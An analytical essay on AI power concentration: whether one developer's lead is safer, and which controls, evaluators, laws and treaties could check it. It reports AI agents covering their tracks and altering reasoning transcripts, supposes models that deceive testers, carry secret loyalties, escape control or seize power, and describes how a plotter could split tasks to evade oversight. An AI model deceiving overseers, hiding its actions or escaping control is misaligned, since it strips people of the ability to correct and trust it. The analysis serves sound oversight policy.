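Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group gained this much power, including many people who are now rich or influential, but she thinks these potential opponents might fail to act together. Events could move faster than institutions can respond, and people might mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment could distract them, and some of the present elite might become so rich that they saw no reason to resist.

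A developer's employees are among the people best placed to oppose a power grab by its leaders, because they could notice it early. But they do not always oppose the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company needed its employees more than it needed the board. If AI had been doing the employees' work, their threat would have had little effect, and the outcome might have depended on whether the AI systems obeyed the board or Altman.

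Courts can expose secrets as well as punish crimes. Musk's lawsuit made the 2017 emails public, but only about seven years after Sutskever and Brockman wrote them. A judge relies on officials and police to enforce a ruling. They can enforce one against a company as long as they don't depend on its AI, but a head of government who had replaced them with loyal machines could ignore the court.

A leader's dependence on suppliers may last longer, because its AI needs chips, electricity and factories. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to expand quickly into the physical world, for instance by converting car factories to make robots. But he thinks a company would at first pay millions of people to do the work, with AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. Those people could refuse, and so could the firms that sold the materials. Kokotajlo argues that a fully automated robot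 economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass can. The comparison with grass suggests that such growth is physically possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could build such an economy.

The public can resist through elections, protests and strikes. Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her example, political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the largest state handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters who understood this could still vote for someone else, but if the oligarchs ignored the result, a general strike would no longer hurt them.

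## Is it safer for one developer to be far ahead?

A large lead could make superintelligence safer, because the developer could stop to fix problems without losing first place. It would also leave nobody able to correct that developer's mistakes or resist its aims. The leading company is typically seven weeks ahead, which gives it little time to fix anything, so the dispute is mostly about larger leads than any company has yet. Whether one company or a group of countries holds the lead also matters.

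### The case for a large lead

Alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developer intends, takes time. Suppose a new model shows signs of deceiving its testers. A developer two years ahead can spend six months finding out why and still be first. A developer seven weeks ahead would finish the same investigation more than four months behind its rival, which might by then have released a model with the same fault. Leopold Aschenbrenner reasoned this way when he contrasted a two-year lead with a two-month one, arguing that a leader could use part of its lead to work on safety, for example by putting extra work into alignment during an intelligence explosion. He has since founded an AI investment fund, so he has a financial interest in the industry's growth.

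In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, if developers used it for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently enough to show the faults that now worry him. On this view, extra time is most useful when models are advanced enough to study but not yet too powerful to stop.

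A large lead also means that fewer organisations hold a dangerous model at any moment. Each holder might lose the weights to a thief, sell access to the wrong customer or publish the weights. If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of such a failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 23 per cent. Some developers are also less careful than others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a CAISI test that used a common technique for defeating safeguards. A 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

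A lead only delays the spread of a capability, but defenders can use that time. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

### A company's lead and a group of countries' lead

In its paper, Anthropic calls for democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, but does not ask for a lead of its own. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. To widen the gap, Anthropic recommends stricter controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI does more of the research.

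The paper argues that a large lead would be safer because a close race would push American and Chinese companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also argues that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead.

However, a lead over China does not stop American companies from racing one another. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of American developers are at the frontier. If the best two are seven weeks apart, the first can delay by only seven weeks on its own before the second catches up, even with China 24 months behind. The two could spend most of those 24 months on safety only if they slowed down together.

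Amodei tries to solve this problem in his September essay. He wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to then seek an agreement with China. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so he suggests limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* He also wants to keep China behind in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft.

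This is a better argument for a large lead than one that relies on a single careful company, because several developers could still check one another and elected governments would set some of the rules. But it offers little reassurance to countries outside the group. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". One newspaper's reaction is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, but it gives no reason to expect that a larger American lead would make China more cooperative.

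Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma that nobody questions.

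Anthropic would benefit from much of what it recommends. Export controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would help it find customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to his setting the pace, because Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the current leader would keep its lead. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

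### The case against a single leader

A developer far ahead of everyone else could wrongly conclude that its model was aligned without anybody noticing the mistake, because outsiders would have only much weaker models to test it with. Customers and governments that disliked the developer's decisions would also have no comparable product to switch to, whereas the Pentagon had alternatives in its dispute with Anthropic.

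The leader's values would also spread with its product. With no serious competitor, its choices about what the model refuses to do would affect almost everyone. Sam Altman has warned that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview, according to Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in a post on 14 September 2026 he treated such a concentration of power as one of two great dangers, along with AI taking control away from people.

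OpenAI makes the commercial version of this argument in its November essay, where it says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It published the essay a few weeks after Anthropic's newest model took first place on two leading indices, so it had an obvious interest in opposing a single winner.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long wanted AI to be widely distributed. In a 2024 open letter he argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and a year later he wrote that each person should direct their own superintelligence. He and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also oppose Anthropic's proposed safety legislation. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese news report, they expect it to burden new developers and let established companies capture the regulator. Meta would gain from weaker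 rules and from free models that undercut its rivals' prices, while Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's later outline for a law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare most newcomers.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a bigger danger than any other associated with AI. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants and thinks democracy needs a variety of them for the same reason it needs a variety of newspapers. LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so he has less reason to fear letting anyone download one. He worked for Meta while it was promoting open models and now runs his own AI company, which is developing a different approach.

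In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project to build AGI with several. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might make China race harder. It could get better security from the government, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure of the overall effect on racing and security. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have more resources and fewer competitors to restrain it. They concluded that merging the projects would probably be a mistake.

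Trying to build a lead can also speed up the race. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can exert some of this influence without being first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards this as a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's example leads others both to build superintelligence faster and to adopt its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. A lead large enough to frighten other states would also give them a reason to attack before the leader could use it.

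### Stopping every other project

Even if a careful leader aligns its own superintelligence, a follower can still build a dangerous one when the lead runs out a year or two later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, therefore argued that the first group with an aligned system would need to use it for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. He meant this to illustrate how powerful the act would have to be, not as an actual plan. He has since called for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

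According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman described a version of this idea and two alternatives to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. In what he called the "Eliezer plan", the first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting economic power to deprive everyone else of compute and "melts everyone else's GPUs". He called this obviously terrible and said he mentioned it only for completeness. 龙 reports that some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic because Eliezer Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. None of the reports suggests that Anthropic has such a plan.

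The case for a pivotal act is strongest if one careless project could kill everyone and governments cannot stop it. An aligned superintelligence might disable chips without hurting anybody, and its owner could otherwise leave the world alone. But the owner could use the same ability to stop anyone from ever challenging it, and outsiders would have to trust that the owner's intentions were good.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that a company's plan to shut down every other AI project by force does harm long before anyone carries it out, because it helps create the hostility that was supposed to justify the plan. Rivals that suspect such a plan will share less safety research, guard their systems and try to finish first, and governments may treat the company as a threat. The company's own employees also have reason to distrust one another, because someone among them will eventually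 direct the use of force.

Critch also disputed the claim that only a private group could act in time. A developer with a very capable system could demonstrate the danger to governments and help them develop ways to monitor chips. Governments could then decide whether to close projects. This would be slower than a secret attack, and it might fail if a major power refused to take part. But it would require much less trust in one company, and rivals would have less reason to attack first.

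Altman's other two options try to stop dangerous projects without giving one company control. He favours an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The other option, which he credits to Demis Hassabis, would in effect merge the main developers into an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. Such an institution could be far ahead of everyone else and still answer to many governments. Its safety would depend heavily on whether those governments could control it in practice, since a small staff might run the world's only frontier system.

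### How much time alignment needs

A large lead is most valuable if making a superintelligence safe is hard but not extremely hard. If it takes a few weeks of extra work, today's leads may be enough, and there is little reason to accept a single leader. If it takes a year or two, as Amodei's estimate suggests, a lead of 12 to 24 months could prevent a disaster. If it takes decades, no realistic lead is long enough, and only an agreement to stop would help.

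Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks safety is achievable, or why the company would recognise in time that it was not. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI also warns that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, extra time for alignment would not be enough, and developers would also have to limit how intelligent they made their systems.

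### How far defence can match attack

Suppose a single developer with a large lead has time to be careful, so the chance that it builds a system that tries to seize power, whether for itself or for the developer's leaders, is 10 per cent. Five close rivals are in a hurry, so each has a 20 per cent chance, independent of the others. The table shows how much the chance of a successful seizure depends on whether the other systems can contain a hostile one.

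| | Careful, 10 per cent each | Hurried, 20 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 20% |
| Five developers, where one hostile system is enough for disaster | 41% | 67% |
| Five developers, where disaster requires at least three | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Suppose one careful leader has a 10 per cent chance of building a hostile system, and each of five hurried rivals has a 20 per cent chance. If attack is much easier than defence, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent with the single leader and 67 per cent with the five rivals. If well-behaved systems can contain a hostile minority, the five rivals are safer. LeCun has relied on this second possibility, arguing that good AI systems would defeat bad ones.

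The numbers are invented, and the failures would probably not be independent, because developers use similar methods and a fault in one company's training may appear in all five. In the extreme case, five hurried developers would all fail together 20 per cent of the time, and the majority would offer no protection. Some attacks are also harder to defend against than others. Software makers can repair a flaw within days once they know about it, but vaccines against an engineered virus would take much longer to reach billions of people.

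### Whether the leader would slow down

Developers sometimes slow down even when their rivals are close. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That uncertainty would limit even a company that really was ahead, because it can use a lead for safety work only if it knows it has one. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not give ground in the competition, according to 龙.

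Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Six weeks is nearly as long as a typical seven-week lead, but it is at most about 12 per cent of the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

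Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. If each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days and no rival waited, a seven-week lead would be gone after four models. The actual delay is probably shorter, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. That is longer than a typical lead, so a company that adopted it alone could fall behind.

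Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise almost worthless. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of full self-improvement from far more powerful AI, which he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Diario TI reports that Anthropic also describes its measures as experiments and has not made them permanent.

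These cases show that companies with short leads will give up weeks, but nobody has seen how a company with a two-year lead would behave. It could delay for much longer and still be ahead. But its investors would expect a return, and it could earn more than any company before it while nobody else could offer a comparable product. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A two-year delay would therefore cost the leader a great deal even if no rival could catch up.

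## What arrangements would limit the power that a lead confers?

Almost every arrangement that could restrain the leading developer has to exist before the lead begins, because a typical lead of seven weeks is too short to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or build a team of auditors. Once in place, a few safeguards can work within days, such as an engineer who refuses to approve a request or an outside evaluator who already works in the building. As of December 2026, most of these safeguards are voluntary and meant mainly to catch misbehaving AI rather than ambitious executives.

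### Controls inside the developer

A company can require several people to approve any powerful internal use of its models, such as removing a model's refusals or giving it a large share of the compute. Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its weights since 2025, but only to guard against theft. A chief executive could get around a wider rule on internal use by choosing approvers whose careers depend on the company and telling them the matter is urgent. This would be harder if one approver answered to somebody outside the company, but that would have to be arranged before a crisis.

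Logs record who asked a model to do what. To stop executives from quietly editing them, a company can give each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing one entry invalidates every code after it. If an outside body keeps copies of the codes, even the company's administrators can't rewrite the record unnoticed. They could still run a model on machines that keep no log, so the outside body also needs to know how many chips the company has and what the chips are used for.

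Someone also has to read the logs quickly. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks and modify transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the records "super, super unreliable". The investigators relied on such tools because they had too much material to read themselves, and they spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

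Auditors can also search a model for secret loyalties. In 2025 Anthropic tested a similar search by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded by studying the model's internal workings, behaviour and training data. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors looking for a real secret loyalty might face a far more capable model and a developer that withheld the training data. They would also have to examine the models that helped train it, since a loyalty can pass from one model to the next.

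An employee can warn the authorities within hours, faster than any audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed the chief executive's unusual access would have to rely on more general laws. A plotter could also reduce the risk of being reported by telling fewer people, which becomes easier as AI takes over the staff's work.

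### Claude's constitution

If AI replaces the people who could refuse to help seize power, developers can try to train the AI to refuse. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that describes how they should think and behave. The version published in January 2026 lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including helping any person or group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of military, economic or social control. The constitution compares Claude to the "many hands" that such seizures have needed in the past, and asks it to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

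Claude has to judge for itself whether an attempt to gain power is illegitimate. The constitution suggests asking whether the person is using a fair process, such as winning an election or building a better product. Claude should also consider whether courts and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

A trained refusal works immediately, however short the lead. But Anthropic's constitution covers its general-use Claude models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Chan told reporters that models inside AI companies may have had little safety testing and may run without internal safeguards. A plotter could also divide a plan into tasks that look like ordinary work, such as asking one copy of a model to reorganise access to a server and another to rewrite a test.

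Retraining is a harder problem, because a leader who controlled training could remove the refusal. Under its constitution, Claude should not resist correction by Anthropic, since a model that did so over a mistaken belief could be very dangerous. Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere. For now, it should also practically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. If Anthropic's official decision-making were responsible for extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Claude would therefore neither prevent the retraining nor warn anyone, so human approvers or outside evaluators would have to notice it.

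### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while only the developer's staff are using the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with nearly the same access as an employee.

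Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. By 15 October, a team from METR had started work at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. That was more than nine weeks after Sam Altman's pledge, which is longer than a typical lead would last.

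The terms on which outside evaluators work with AI companies differ between companies and between evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
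|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it. |

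NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. These restrictions could make a power grab much harder to detect, because an unapproved employee who suspected an executive could not discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but does not think it fulfils Altman's pledge.

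Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass that test, because it would be doing what the people who trained it intended. Auditors looking for secret loyalties therefore have to check whose intentions the model serves.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which is evaluating its models, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

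Evaluators with inside access can still learn a great deal. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that began before the September pledge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. In September, Anthropic had said only that it saw no sustained doubling. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including models that Anthropic had not released. One of these had finished training in July, about four months before METR's findings came out in November.

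METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer that measures its own models can miss such a threshold by accident, or deliberately if it wants to hide its progress.

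Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Developers could avoid part of this conflict by disclosing what a model can do without explaining how they built it. To react in time, a government mainly needs to know the model's capabilities, while a rival would gain more from learning the methods behind them.

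An 11-week investigation would outlast a typical lead, so evaluators need permission to raise an alarm before they finish their report. A determined lead developer could still move its most dangerous work to computers the evaluators can't see, or end their access. If the evaluators were free to announce that they had lost access, the announcement would warn governments and rivals.

### Laws and the White House Accord

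*United States*, a late-2026 overview of American rules by the lawyer Tam, reports that Congress has not passed any of the proposals for compulsory audits, incident reports or powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Several states have acted on their own, and the European Union has had rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
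|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents |
| Connecticut's law | Adopted | Internal channels for reporting risks, and whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
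| EU AI Act | Duties already apply to these models | Risk assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, external auditors and review by a board committee |

California requires a developer to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those deadlines are short enough to matter, but the developer's summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use are normally due to the state only every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI that escapes its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it might not cover an obedient AI that attacked a competitor under an executive's supervision.

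The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $70 billion a year, earns that much in roughly eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or about $2.1 billion for a company of that size. But the EU's duties mostly concern models that a developer puts on the market, so a leader that used its best model only internally might avoid them.

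Courts take months even when officials act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack four months earlier. Laws can do more to restrain the leading developer if they require logs, evaluators and reporting channels in advance and give officials clear authority to stop a project in an emergency.

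The Accord applies to most of the leading American developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. They met officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

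Some of the Accord's controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. But if a chief executive told a model to enter a rival's systems, the people running the model would expect the access. An independent board committee could object, but only if it learned of the order and the company still obeyed its board. The leading developer could also leave the Accord without legal penalty.

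A separate executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is more than half of a typical lead, so officials could learn something useful in time. But the leading developer can avoid the review by never releasing its model.

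### Shared defences and promises to help a rival

A leader can give others the means to defend themselves, as Anthropic did when it gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It had added another 150 organisations by early June, according to Fortune (2026). *AI-Enabled Coups* favours sharing powerful models among several independent parties, because a legislature or court with a model as good as the president's could check the president's claims and look for hidden loyalties in government systems.

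A leader can start sharing its model within days if the recipients already have vetted staff and secure computers. Sharing works less well if they first have to hire people. A determined leader could share a weaker model, keep the most useful security flaws to itself, or hide a loyalty to itself in the version it shared. Recipients would be safer with models from two competing developers, but this is possible only while the follower is close behind.

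OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. The promise was meant to prevent a last-minute race in which both sides skipped precautions.

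OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a leading rival and help it instead would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and how likely it is to succeed. The two companies would also have to agree on the details when each had the most to lose. Altman's remark to his staff that OpenAI could not give ground suggests that the company is not preparing to step aside. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, the leader would gain its help and have one fewer competitor. The combined project would have more time for safety but fewer outsiders able to check it, so the promise reduces the danger of racing more than the danger of concentrated power.

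### Joint projects between states

A multinational project would give several governments joint control of the most capable model from the start. The members could pool money and chips, and divide the authority to run the model so that no single state or director could use it alone. Private companies now build the leading models, and no group of governments controls any of them.

Such institutions take years to create. European governments set up a provisional council for CERN in 1952 and formally established the laboratory in 1954. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. A 1946 American plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections and on when the Americans would give up their bombs.

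The country that hosts the data centre could also seize a joint project by sending in soldiers. The members could make a seizure less useful by splitting the model weights, or the keys needed to decrypt them, among several countries, though a host with copies of the code and data might train a replacement. The project would also have to stop its members from running better models at home, or it would soon fall behind.

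### Limits on the pace of progress

A limit on pace would keep the capability gap small even if the leader remained seven weeks ahead, but only if inspectors caught cheating quickly. If the agreed pace is today's 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index and one developer secretly advances at 150 points a year, it gains about 3 extra points in a week, 11 in a month and 33 in three months. Monthly inspections might therefore be adequate against a modest violation but dangerously slow during an intelligence explosion. Inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and check records of large training runs, but they would find it much harder to notice a better algorithm running on the same chips.

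Developers may need trust as well as inspections. *Racing to Ruin*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, mathematically models two companies developing a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. A disaster would permanently wipe out both companies' profits. Each company is unsure whether its rival is rational and would stop after seeing the other company stop. This account of the model comes from *Import AI 468* by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which has called for a slower pace.

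If the companies trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until the disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever is small. It falls roughly with the inverse square of the odds that the other is rational, so a tenfold rise in those odds cuts the chance about a hundredfold.

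Better monitoring can initially make an agreement less stable, because a company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has proof. Monitoring has to become fast enough that continuing until then is no longer worthwhile. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A company that hoped to use superintelligence to disable its rival would have an additional reason to continue, so agreement could be harder to reach than in the model.

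Competition law is another obstacle, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison. A developer can legally delay its own model, but an agreement among the main developers to delay theirs could look like an attempt to keep prices high. The government could order a common limit or grant the narrow exemptions that Amodei wants.

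Officials can give quick guidance in an emergency if they have prepared for it. In 2020 the American competition authorities promised to answer companies' questions about joint COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar procedure for AI could work even if a lead lasted only weeks, though companies would need to work out most of the technical terms beforehand. A badly written exemption from competition law would protect the leading companies from newcomers and preserve the lead it was meant to limit. An exemption should therefore cover only specific safety measures and limits on the pace of development, and companies should still compete on price and for customers.

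### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, combines many of these ideas. It is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the scenario, developers would build superintelligence in 2030 if no one intervened, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040 through a verified agreement. Companies in several countries advance slowly in the meantime.

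Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, ranks concentration of power second among the dangers it addresses, after loss of control and ahead of a world war. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that racing through recursive self-improvement would be "a power grab" even if the developer kept control of its AI.

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look*. A follower with enough compute could then reproduce most of the leader's discoveries, so a lead would confer much less power. But as McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions suggests, openness without a limit on pace could speed everyone up, so the plan needs both.

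A government could defeat the plan by running a secret project, but that project's advantage would probably be small if the inspected projects were using far more chips and publishing their methods. It would be more dangerous after a complete shutdown that had destroyed most other AI chips. This is one reason to prefer a controlled slowdown to a shutdown, although a slowdown leaves the industry able to accelerate again if the agreement collapses.

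No government has adopted the plan, and it cannot start within weeks. In the scenario, AI becomes a central issue in the 2028 American election, and little important happens until the United States reaches an agreement with China. Kokotajlo now regrets that order of events. He told Lawfare that serious domestic rules would probably come first and make an agreement with China more likely. He was encouraged by a petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies who wanted the government to be able to slow development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries.

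A reader commenting on the release post asked why the American government would not take over the companies. The reader doubted that leaders who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and cited the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations. A takeover could make the agreement with China easier to carry out, but it would undermine the plan's aim of spreading power.

### Checks on the overseers

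A body strong enough to restrain every developer could become the most dangerous institution. To stop unauthorised superintelligence anywhere, it would need to know where the chips are and be able to shut down any project, which is close to the power of Bostrom's singleton. A president or a group of officials who captured the body could close competing projects and keep one for themselves. The Forethought estimate assigns more risk to heads of government than to company leaders, so this objection applies especially to oversight run by one government.

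Dividing oversight among several bodies can reduce the danger of concentrated power. Inspectors could be allowed to examine a model but not to run it for their own purposes. A separate authority could order a pause, subject to court review, that expires unless renewed. Evaluators from several organisations could report to the president and to legislators from more than one party.

These checks must not make emergency action too slow. One solution is to require less agreement to pause a project than to use its model in powerful ways. If five independent bodies oversee a project, any one of them might be able to order a seven-day pause, while a powerful use of the model would require the consent of all five, so no single body could use it to rule the others. A hostile or captured body could still block useful work by ordering one pause after another, so pausing for more than seven days should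 require a majority.
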